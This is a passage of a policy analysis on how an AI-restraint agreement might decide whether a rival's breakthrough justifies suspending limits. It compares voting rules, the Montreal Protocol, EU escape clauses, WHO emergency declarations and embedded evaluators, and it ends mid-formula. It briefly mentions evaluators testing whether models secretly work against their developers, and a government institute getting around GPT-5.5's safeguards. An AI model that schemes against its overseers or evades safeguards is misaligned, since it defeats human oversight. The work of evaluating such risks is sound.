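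Governments would also differ from the jurors in the model, who want the same outcome and cannot compare evidence before they vote. Allies could pool their intelligence, and would then have much less reason to guess what the others know. The theory applies best where members keep their evidence secret and each expects the others to know more. A small state in an AI coalition might well be in that position, and might approve a declaration because it assumes the larger states would not all be wrong.

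### Voters with a stake

A member may also ignore the evidence and vote for what it wants. Suppose two of the five members always vote yes because they want to be free of the limits. A four-vote rule then needs only two of the three honest members. The members would declare an emergency in 90% of real emergencies but also in 10% of other cases, and the share of declarations that are correct would fall from 85% to 31%. If two members always vote no, a declaration can never pass under the four-vote rule. Under a three-vote rule, all three honest members would have to vote yes, which they would do in 51% of real emergencies.

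Honest members may also split because their thresholds differ. Suppose five governments all put the probability of a breakthrough at 60%, but their thresholds for declaring one are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Three would vote yes and two no. If the rule requires three votes, the probability must exceed 50%, the threshold of the third most willing government. If it requires four, the probability must exceed 70%. More intelligence about the rival would settle this dispute only if it moved the probability past a government's threshold.

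### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

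About 150 of the 198 parties count as developing countries, so they could reach two-thirds alone. Because an adjustment also needs a majority in each group, they cannot impose one on the richer countries unless most of those countries agree. The richer countries likewise need the support of most developing countries. The original rule instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave weight to the largest users. The parties replaced it in 1990, when they were trying to bring more developing countries into the protocol.

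In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a party that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to accept a compromise. But the adjustments have mostly brought phase-outs forward, so they provide little evidence of how the rule would work for a contested request for release.

The procedure is also slow. A party must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. An AI coalition that copied these periods would need about a year to act, roughly twice the American lead over China. It could keep the double majority and shorten the timetable, though the parties to the Montreal Protocol use the first six months to study the evidence.

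### How the EU loosened its spending limits

The European Union has a procedure that comes closer to a breakthrough exception. Its fiscal rules limit how fast a government's spending can grow, and a "national escape clause" lets one government temporarily exceed its limit. Since 2025 governments have used the clause to raise military spending in response to Russia's war in Ukraine.

The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) sets out the steps. A government submits a request, the European Commission analyses it and makes a recommendation, and the Council, in which national ministers sit, may approve it within four weeks. The government qualifies only if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances. The extra spending must not endanger those finances in the medium term, and the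 Council must set an end date.

The Council decides by qualified majority, the EU's usual voting rule, which ordinarily requires 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The required share of states generally rises to 72% (20 states) when the Council isn't acting on a formal Commission proposal. Escape clause decisions rest on a Commission recommendation rather than a proposal, which suggests that the 72% threshold applies. But the treaty article on economic surveillance applies the 55% threshold to some recommendations, and in those cases it excludes the vote of the state concerned.

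From 2025 to 2028, a state that uses the clause for defence can exceed its spending limit by as much as its defence spending has risen since 2024, up to 1.5% of GDP a year. Within that cap, it can breach the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP without consequences, according to Euronews (2025). The Council approved the first 15 requests in July 2025, but Germany had to wait because it had not yet submitted its medium-term budget plan. Austria became the 17th user in February 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and Spain the 18th on 12 June, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*.

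Two-thirds of EU members have obtained release from a rule meant to bind them all, and the Council of the EU does not appear to have refused anyone. Spain's case suggests that the conditions were easy to meet. Its defence spending rose from 0.9% of GDP in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025, but the Council accepted that the increase had a major impact on public finances, partly because Spain had promised to keep spending enough to meet its NATO commitments. The Council approved the request 60 days after Spain made it, and the approval covered a period that had begun the year before.

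This need not mean that the vote failed. The Commission had invited every member state to use the clause, and national leaders had welcomed this, so the Council was carrying out a policy that most governments already supported. Each minister also had reason to approve a neighbour's request, since their own government might make the same one. The population requirement gave some protection against a bloc of states approving one another's requests. The 15 states released in July 2025 could have met the 55% test this way if each could vote on its own request, but they had less than a third of the EU's population.

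The cap and the end date probably did more than the vote to limit the exception. Statisticians will calculate each state's exact allowance once they have its final spending figures, so a government cannot claim other spending as defence. Even so, the exception has grown. Equipment ordered before the end of 2028 can still count when it arrives later, and new guidance in August 2026 extended the clause to energy-security measures such as nuclear power and electricity grids, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026).

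An AI exception could include a similar cap, raising the training limit only as far as the rival's advance required. That advance would be harder to measure than military spending, because nobody publishes official statistics on a rival's secret models. AI developers would also be more tempted than EU ministers were to approve weak claims, because a general release would immediately free every developer with a vote, while each EU decision freed only one government.

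### Who would vote on an AI breakthrough

An agreement between only the United States and China could not use a supermajority, because a declaration would need either one vote or both. With the error rates used above, requiring one vote would catch 96% of real emergencies but raise a false alarm in 36% of other cases. Requiring both would catch 64% and cut false alarms to 4% if each government judged honestly, but a government accused of cheating would vote no. A third member would make a two-to-one vote possible, but both governments would have to accept that an outsider could side with their rival.

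The companies at the frontier could form a larger group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord, and if suspending the agreement took four of their five votes, no single company could release the others or block their release. But all five are American, and they would probably depend on the same US government briefing for information about a secret Chinese project. Their commercial interests would also conflict, because a limit on training holds back the leaders and lets the others catch up. A company that is behind might therefore vote against release even in a real emergency. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because rivals would be deciding together what each may develop.

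Giving every member one vote would be simple, but large developers might not accept it. Votes in proportion to computing power would satisfy them but would give the most votes to the states with the most to gain from release. A state with 60% of the computing power could block any declaration under a two-thirds rule and make one alone under a 60% rule.

Requiring separate majorities in two groups, as the Montreal Protocol does, works only if each group has enough members. In Finke's scenario, the 33 signatories would be the NATO countries and China. With equal votes and a two-thirds rule, 22 NATO members could release everyone over China's objection. Separate majorities for NATO and for China would give China a veto, because it would be the only member of its group. To avoid both results, the coalition would need other states that sometimes side with China and sometimes don't.

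Finke suggests that if unanimous approval of the conditions for relaxing an agreement seems too unlikely, the signatories could designate a subset whose approval is sufficient. The parties could settle a breakthrough claim in the same way. A subset consisting of the United States and China would amount to a joint commission. States without frontier developers would have less to gain from release from the agreement, but they would also know less about the technology.

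Restricting the vote to states that can build frontier AI would also bias it towards those that thought building it was a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties lack the means to act only because they decided earlier that acting would be wrong. A country that had chosen not to build large data centres would lose its say over whether others could build them. Its population would still bear the consequences of a race, which is the usual argument for giving a vote to everyone affected.

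Their 2013 paper also considers a case in which four of five countries agree to abide by a majority vote on a project to cool the planet, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper suggests that the four may fairly exclude the fifth, since it would influence their decision without giving up anything. An AI coalition would find this hard to apply, because a government that intended to ignore a vote it lost would not say so in advance, and the coalition might consider it more important to have that government's chips covered by the agreement than to hold a fair vote.

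The accused member's own vote is a more practical problem. If one of five members is the suspect and always votes no, a four-vote rule requires all the others to agree, and they would declare only 41% of real emergencies. Excluding the suspect and requiring three of the remaining four votes would raise that to 82%, but the group would also declare an emergency in 2.7% of cases where there was none. About 61% of declarations would then be correct. The suspect's close allies might still vote to protect it, and excluding them too could leave only its opponents to vote.

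Excluding the accused also gives members a reason to accuse likely opponents, because an accusation removes the opponent's vote. Penalties for false claims could discourage this, as could requiring some other members to support an accusation before the suspect loses its vote. The rule should also specify whether abstentions count. The Montreal Protocol counts only parties present and voting, while an abstention in a qualified-majority vote of the EU Council has the same effect as a vote against. In an AI emergency, some governments will not have decided in time, and under the EU's method their abstentions would help keep the limits in place.

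## Decisions by an independent body

If a coalition excludes the suspect and its allies from a vote, their opponents may be the only ones left to decide. The parties could avoid this by letting people who represent none of them decide. The agreement doesn't limit an independent body, so the body has no restrictions to escape by suspending it, and no party can veto its findings. But it usually has to learn about a rival's progress from governments and companies that have a stake in what it decides.

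### What independence requires

A body's independence depends partly on who appoints its members and who can remove them. An official who needs the parties' votes for a second term has a reason to please them. A party that pays voluntarily can also put pressure on the body by threatening to stop. The body needs access to evidence that the parties haven't selected for it, and its members must be free to refuse instructions from governments and companies. Even a panel of professors with lifetime appointments would learn little about a secret data centre if it could read only what governments chose to send.

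The parties must also choose whether the body only reports facts or can release them from the agreement. A reporting body can estimate the probability that a rival's advance is real, but governments with different thresholds could accept its estimate and still disagree about whether it is high enough to release them. A body with the power to release them would settle that disagreement, but it would have to choose the threshold itself, and that choice is as much political as technical.

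A body with no stake in the decision is protected from bias but can still make honest mistakes. If it judged only as well as a single voter in the earlier examples, about one in six of its declarations would be correct. To get half of them right, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4%, which would require better evidence.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

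The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has the longest record of decisions like these. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The procedure has five steps:

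1. A government that identifies a possible emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to verify news reports and other unofficial information.
2. The Director-General picks outside experts from a standing roster to form an Emergency Committee. At least one should be an expert whom the affected country has nominated.
3. The affected government presents its views, and the committee advises on whether the event is an emergency and what countries should do.
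4. The Director-General decides, taking into account the committee's advice, the government's information, the scientific evidence and the risk of spread. The advice is not binding.
5. If there is an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations that lapse after three months unless renewed.

The WHO's constitution forbids the Director-General from taking instructions from any government. The WHO is less independent in other ways. Member states elect the Director-General for five years and can grant a second term, most of the budget comes from voluntary contributions, and the WHO cannot enter a country to investigate without its permission.

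A WHO emergency declaration does not release a state from any obligation. The WHO's recommendations aren't binding, and governments can restrict travel without a declaration, though they must justify measures that go well beyond its advice. The WHO's record is therefore better evidence of how well an outside body can recognise an emergency under pressure than of what happens when its finding frees the parties to act.

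### Four declarations

The Emergency Committees normally look for consensus and don't publish a count of votes, but officials described the divisions over COVID-19 and mpox.

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | Declared | Time since the first report to the WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour at its first meeting | 25 April 2009 | About 1 week |
| Ebola | Unanimously in favour | 8 August 2014 | Nearly 20 weeks |
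| COVID-19 | Almost evenly split on 22–23 January, in favour on 30 January | 30 January 2020 | About 4 weeks |
| Mpox | 11 to 3 against in June, 9 to 6 against in July | 23 July 2022 | About 10 weeks |

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the H1N1 emergency on the day the committee first met. The controversy was mainly about her later decision, on 11 June 2009, to raise the WHO's separate pandemic alert to its highest phase. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how severe it was, and some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at the highest phase. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with unused vaccine. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who had worked on the WHO's influenza guidance had also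 done paid work for drug companies.

A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of wrongdoing. It criticised the WHO for failing to measure severity and for keeping the names of most Emergency Committee members secret until the emergency ended. The secrecy was meant to shield members from pressure, but it prevented outsiders from checking their interests. The charge of overreaction is hard to assess. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

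Chan was still Director-General when Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, warned in June that the outbreak was out of control, but she did not convene the committee until 6 August. By then the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The Associated Press obtained internal documents showing that WHO officials had worried that a declaration would anger those countries and damage their economies. In 2015, a panel led by Barbara Stocking called the delay unjustifiable. The criticism over H1N1 may have made Chan more cautious, though poor information and deference to governments could also explain the delay. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, so it could not have met sooner on its own.

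In January 2020 the committee did meet early, but it was divided over the new coronavirus. Some members thought it was too soon to declare an emergency when the rules allowed no lower level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, waited. The committee met again a week later and supported a declaration, which he made the same day. Confirmed cases had risen that week from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. But it also found that most governments did little between the declaration and March, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

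Mpox is the clearest case of a decision by one person. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency against the advice of most of the committee, which no Director-General had done before. The WHO had received reports of about 16,000 cases from 75 countries, but only five deaths. Opponents of a declaration pointed out that the disease was mostly mild and posed little risk to the general public, and they feared that an alarm would stigmatise gay men. Supporters argued that the outbreak met the legal test and that the chance to contain it was shrinking. Both sides had the same data but disagreed about whether it was worse to declare an emergency needlessly or to fail to declare a real one. Cases fell from August, but vaccination, changes in behaviour and growing immunity may explain the fall better than the declaration does. No international review like those of the other three outbreaks appears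 to have settled who was right.

After the Ebola outbreak, a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine proposed giving the decision to a standing committee protected from political pressure. Such a committee might have acted sooner in 2014. But if it had voted as the mpox committee did in July 2022, it would not have declared an emergency. A single official can break a deadlock among experts but can also delay a decision for months. An AI body that took as long to decide as the WHO did over Ebola would use up about two-thirds of a seven-month lead.

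### The amended health rules

To make the WHO more independent, the Independent Panel proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General, more funding from compulsory dues, and the power to investigate at short notice and to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. The International Health Regulations have since changed, but not in most of these respects. The United States began the amendment process, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026). The member states adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024 (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*), and they took effect on 19 September 2025.

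The amended rules add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists cross-border spread and a threat to the capacity of health systems among the conditions for declaring one. The Director-General still decides after hearing a committee. The reviews of Ebola and COVID-19 had recommended an intermediate alert that the WHO could issue before a full emergency. Adding a higher level doesn't help when a committee thinks it is too early to declare even the lower one.

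The amendments became binding on every state that did not object by 19 July 2025. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States and a few other countries formally rejected them, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health security. It considers the rejections misguided. The United States rejected the amendments even though it had started the process that led to them and the WHO's recommendations are not binding.

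### Finke's organisation and expert council

Finke proposes an AI agreement in which a new organisation would write the test for relaxing the limits, and the parties would vote on it. The organisation would have up to five years to write the test, whose conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Finke leaves the vote with the parties because some will fear AI more than others, and an organisation that decided alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members weren't ready to commit to specific measures and agreed to research them first. Under Finke's agreement, the limit on computing power would already apply during the research.

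Finke also considers a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any increase in the limits. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. (Finke writes that the agreement should end if the risk is substantially lower with it in place, presumably a slip, since that would be a reason to keep it.) Governments might not accept the council's conclusion, because they could care more about unemployment than the experts did or be more or less cautious overall. Finke expects them to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty.

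The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems agreed in advance. One problem might be building a capable model that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Even that judgement would depend on how hard the testers tried. In the experiment that Finke cites, no tester defeated a system on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of organised testing, but several people did so within the first five days of a public challenge.

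Neither the organisation nor the council would rule on a rival's breakthrough, because both consider whether AI has become safe enough. A state alarmed by a rival would have to use the withdrawal clause. The parties could still ask a council the narrower question of whether a particular project had exceeded the computing limit. Its experts could answer without deciding how much risk a government should accept.

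### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. The AI industry would provide most of the funding, so that the body could afford leading experts and enough computing power for large tests. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

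The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", and so which developers it covers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, because a developer that helped design a test could train its models to pass it.

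Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would make that judgement or who could end the slowdown. To be complete as a restraint regime, the plan would need to specify whether the board, the US government or each company could release the American companies if a Chinese laboratory pulled ahead during the slowdown.

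It would also provide little evidence about the Chinese laboratory. Hassabis wants the rules to apply to frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The body would have some leverage over companies that want to sell in the US, but a developer keeping its model secret would have no reason to submit it.

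Other industry leaders would give the authority to different bodies. Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to markets and frontier models as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that developers review one another's models before release, Business Standard reported. These reviewers would have the expertise, but they would also be competitors with an interest in finding faults that delay a rival's release.

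### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are the only part of these plans already in operation. They cannot authorise anything, but they could be useful fact-finders, depending on what they can see and publish.

Anthropic has given METR the best access so far. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal,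 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed more restrictive agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. In published findings, Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for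 OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth organisation, Transluce, has a six-week engagement and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A secret breakthrough would probably appear first in such a model, so the restriction would matter a great deal to anyone relying on evaluators to detect one. Zvi also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

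| Body | What it could report | What it could decide | Who would release a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's organisation | Proposed conditions for relaxing the limits | Nothing | The parties, by agreement |
| Finke's expert council | Whether AI has become safer | Whether the limits may rise | The council, if the treaty makes its approval sufficient |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Test results | Which models count as frontier | Each company |
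| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Test results | Which models may enter the US market, and perhaps a slowdown | Hassabis does not say |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Nothing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Findings on agreed topics | Nothing | OpenAI |

### Whether a body without a stake would judge better

The main argument for an independent body is that it would gain nothing from a declaration. It would take the decision away from voters who want to be released from the agreement whatever the evidence shows, and its finding would be harder to dismiss as an excuse. A single head could also act when the experts disagreed, as Tedros did at the WHO. The WHO's record gives this argument some support, since the reviews found no proof that anyone had declared an emergency for gain, and their most serious criticism was of delay. But an AI declaration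 would free companies to pursue enormous profits, so the people making it would face more pressure.

An impartial body still depends on the parties for information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Even a government institute can have this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI was at least cooperating, which a rival with a secret programme would not do.

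Evaluators inside one company also cannot see what its rivals have done. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare them. But the reported terms concern safety, not which company is ahead, and include no provision for METR to tell one company what it has learned at the other. No such arrangement covers Chinese laboratories. A treaty could require every party to admit evaluators and let the body draw conclusions from a refusal, though those conclusions would be as uncertain as the ones governments drew about Japan in 1938.

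A body with access to several rivals would hold information that each of them wanted. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A state might well refuse to show its most advanced work to an organisation that its rival's spies could penetrate.

Another danger is capture, in which the body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Axios reports that critics fear complex certification would entrench the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle it. In a restraint regime, a captured body might release the leading companies from the limits while holding newcomers to them. Financial ties are one way capture could happen. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will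 pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Refusing payment from AI companies helps an evaluator stay independent, but it can still depend on them in other ways. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide it with access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies had affected METR's judgement, including which redactions it chose to dispute. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure,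 since a company could no longer shut out an evaluator it disliked. A compulsory levy paid into a common fund would similarly reduce financial pressure. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) also recommends giving governments and civil society a part in setting the standards. Even with these measures, companies would still employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and the body would have to recruit from them.

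Critics can also object that the officials who make the decision risk only their reputations if they are wrong, and that the blame they expect may distort their judgement. Chan faced accusations of overreacting to H1N1 and of responding too slowly to Ebola. The parties could reduce this problem by making the political choice themselves and writing the threshold into the agreement, for example by requiring a declaration whenever the body puts the probability of a breakthrough above 30%. The body could still skew its estimate to get the result it preferred, and breakthroughs would be too rare to provide a long record for checking its accuracy.

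Governments' attachment to sovereignty may be the hardest obstacle. The United States rejected health rules even though they left it free to ignore the WHO's advice, and it would probably object much more strongly to a body that could hold it to limits on AI. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspectors, but inspectors only establish facts and leave the response to governments. An AI body could be limited to the same role, or the parties could combine its findings with a vote. If the body alone could decide whether to suspend the agreement, a government convinced that a rival had broken through would be tempted to withdraw rather than accept a refusal.

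## Incentives to raise a false alarm

Whoever decides whether to suspend the agreement has to judge claims that a rival has advanced, and those claims can be false for different reasons. An analyst may make an honest error, such as mistaking an ordinary data centre for one built to train AI. An official may interpret weak evidence in a way that suits their employer and sincerely believe the result. A government or company may also announce a breakthrough that it knows has not happened. Penalties can deter lying, but they do much less to correct someone who believes the claim.

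### Who gains from a false alarm

A leading developer that wants to resume work at full speed gains most from a suspension that releases every party, because it has the most computing power to start using again. A lagging developer would rather be released alone, so that it can catch up while the leader stays bound, and it can always point to a rival that is ahead as its excuse.

Others can benefit from a false alarm even without a formal declaration. A military service or intelligence agency that reports a rival is ahead may get a larger budget, and a company that does so may get lighter regulation. Even if the report is an honest error, those who benefit from it have little reason to look for the mistake.

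The supposed rival may also want others to overestimate it. A laboratory looking for investors may exaggerate its progress, and a government may do so to look strong. An observer who believes the boast could then raise a false alarm in good faith.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They lowered their figures gradually. In February 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and in September 1961 they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

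Even that number was too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four. A later US estimate, published by the State Department, also found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex.

The agencies disagreed throughout. The table combines figures from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) with two estimates the State Department has published, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

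| Who made the estimate | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | September 1961 figure for 1961 | September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | About 50 | About 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The order of the 1960 figures fits the agencies' interests. The Air Force operated the American bombers and land-based ICBMs, and a larger Soviet threat strengthened its case for more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. All the agencies shared their evidence, so their figures differed largely because they interpreted it differently.

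But self-interest explains only a small part of the mistake. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times the true figure, but the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, forecast nearly 40 times the true figure, and even the Army and Navy forecast more than 12 times. The State Department had no missiles to buy either, yet its intelligence director thought the Soviet programme through 1961 would be closer to the Air Force's figure than to the CIA's.

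The analysts' main problem was that they had very little evidence. In August 1960 they could not identify a single operational launching site apart from the test range. They concluded that a lack of firm evidence did not show a lack of missiles, because American surveillance could cover only part of a huge and secretive country. They based their figures partly on what they thought the Soviet Union could build and would want to build. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to unrealistically high estimates. He was right, though the same argument would have been dangerous if the Soviet Union had hidden its missiles well.

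Analysts also felt that they had to produce a number. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that prepared the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961, quoted in the CIA's history, that he would have preferred to give no figures for deployment. He thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. Analysts assessing a rival's secret AI project could face the same pressure, and a guess may look much firmer once a government has put a number on it.

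The Soviet Union encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by cultivating an image of great missile strength. American politicians also benefited from it. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He could do so without lying because official estimates supported him for most of that time.

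New evidence, much of it from the first American spy satellites, settled most of the dispute in 1961. The Air Force cut its estimate of the Soviet force by three-quarters, to about 50, but this was still out of line with the other estimates. If an arms agreement had released a country from its obligations whenever the best official estimate showed a rival ahead, the United States could have used that exception in good faith for more than three years before anyone corrected the figures.

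### Why a free claim carries little information

The other members of an agreement will know that a party seeking release benefits if they believe a rival has made a breakthrough. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when such a party can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it, the party can, in equilibrium, credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges become wider, and the report less useful, as the party's interests diverge from the listener's. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof but confirmed that such equilibria exist.

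Suppose one member of a coalition knows how far a rival has advanced, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others think every value equally likely. The others want to loosen the limit by exactly the amount of the advance, while the informed member always wants to loosen it by 0.1 more. If the others believed the exact figures this member reported, it would add 0.1 to each one, so the others cannot trust exact figures.

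The member can still credibly say whether the advance is above or below 0.3. The others then loosen the limit by the average for the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the advance is exactly 0.3, the member wants the limit loosened by 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the smaller response if the advance is below 0.3 and the larger one if it is above, so it reports truthfully.

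If the member wants *b* more than the others do, the dividing point *a* must satisfy

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

When *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing point falls to zero and the member can convey nothing. The same happens in a simple yes-or-no case, where a government that wants release whether or not there is an emergency will always claim one. So if the others put the chance of an emergency at 5% before it spoke, they should still put it at 5% afterwards.

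In a March 2025 policy submission, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead in AI was narrow and shrinking. It cited the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese company it described as state-controlled. It also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI stood to gain if officials believed it, so the submission alone was weak evidence. But the claim about DeepSeek's progress was not necessarily a false alarm. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January for anyone to download, so officials could compare it with OpenAI's models without trusting OpenAI. They would have needed other sources to judge how far the Chinese government controlled DeepSeek.

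### What a declaration should cost

A claim is more informative if a party has to give something up to make it. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies this idea to trade agreements. In its model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, and each government comes under unpredictable pressure from its own industries to raise them. In each period, a government can comply, pay a penalty to raise barriers temporarily, or break the agreement and end cooperation for good.

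A moderate penalty lets a government under severe pressure suspend its obligations and return later, whereas too high a penalty would lead it to abandon the agreement. If the penalty is too low, governments suspend their obligations so often that the agreement achieves little. By openly accepting the penalty, a government signals that it intends to comply in future. No outside authority has to enforce the penalty, because a government that refused it would lose the other government's cooperation.

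Governments also look for the easiest way out of a commitment. Under the main escape clause in world trade rules, a country had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. Duties against "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, usually cost less to impose. Rosendorff and Milner report 92 cases under the main American escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 77 American anti-dumping petitions between 1994 and 1999, or roughly twice as many a year. A breakthrough exception that is burdensome to invoke would similarly do little good if the agreement also had an easy withdrawal clause, or if the exception were in a company policy that the company could rewrite.

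Their model does not address whether a government's excuse is true. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a related problem in which only the government knows how much political pressure it faces. A breakthrough exception rests on a claim about a rival, so the penalty for invoking it has to deter false claims without deterring true ones.

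Let *G*<sub>0</sub> be what a party gains from release when there is no emergency, *G*<sub>1</sub> what it gains in a real one, and *K* the cost of making a declaration. A party that knows there is no emergency will declare one anyway if *G*<sub>0</sub> exceeds *K*. In a real emergency it will declare if *G*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *K*. The cost therefore stops false claims and permits true ones when

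*G*<sub>0</sub> < *K* < *G*<sub>1</sub>.

A party has less reason to avoid a false alarm if it gains at least as much from one as from a true alarm. This could be the case for the party in the lead. Suspending the agreement lets it profit from being ahead when no rival is close, but it may have to spend most of those profits on the race if a rival has nearly caught up.

A later review can help. Suppose it exposes a false claim with probability *q*, wrongly condemns a true one with probability *r*, and imposes a penalty *S* in either case. The condition becomes

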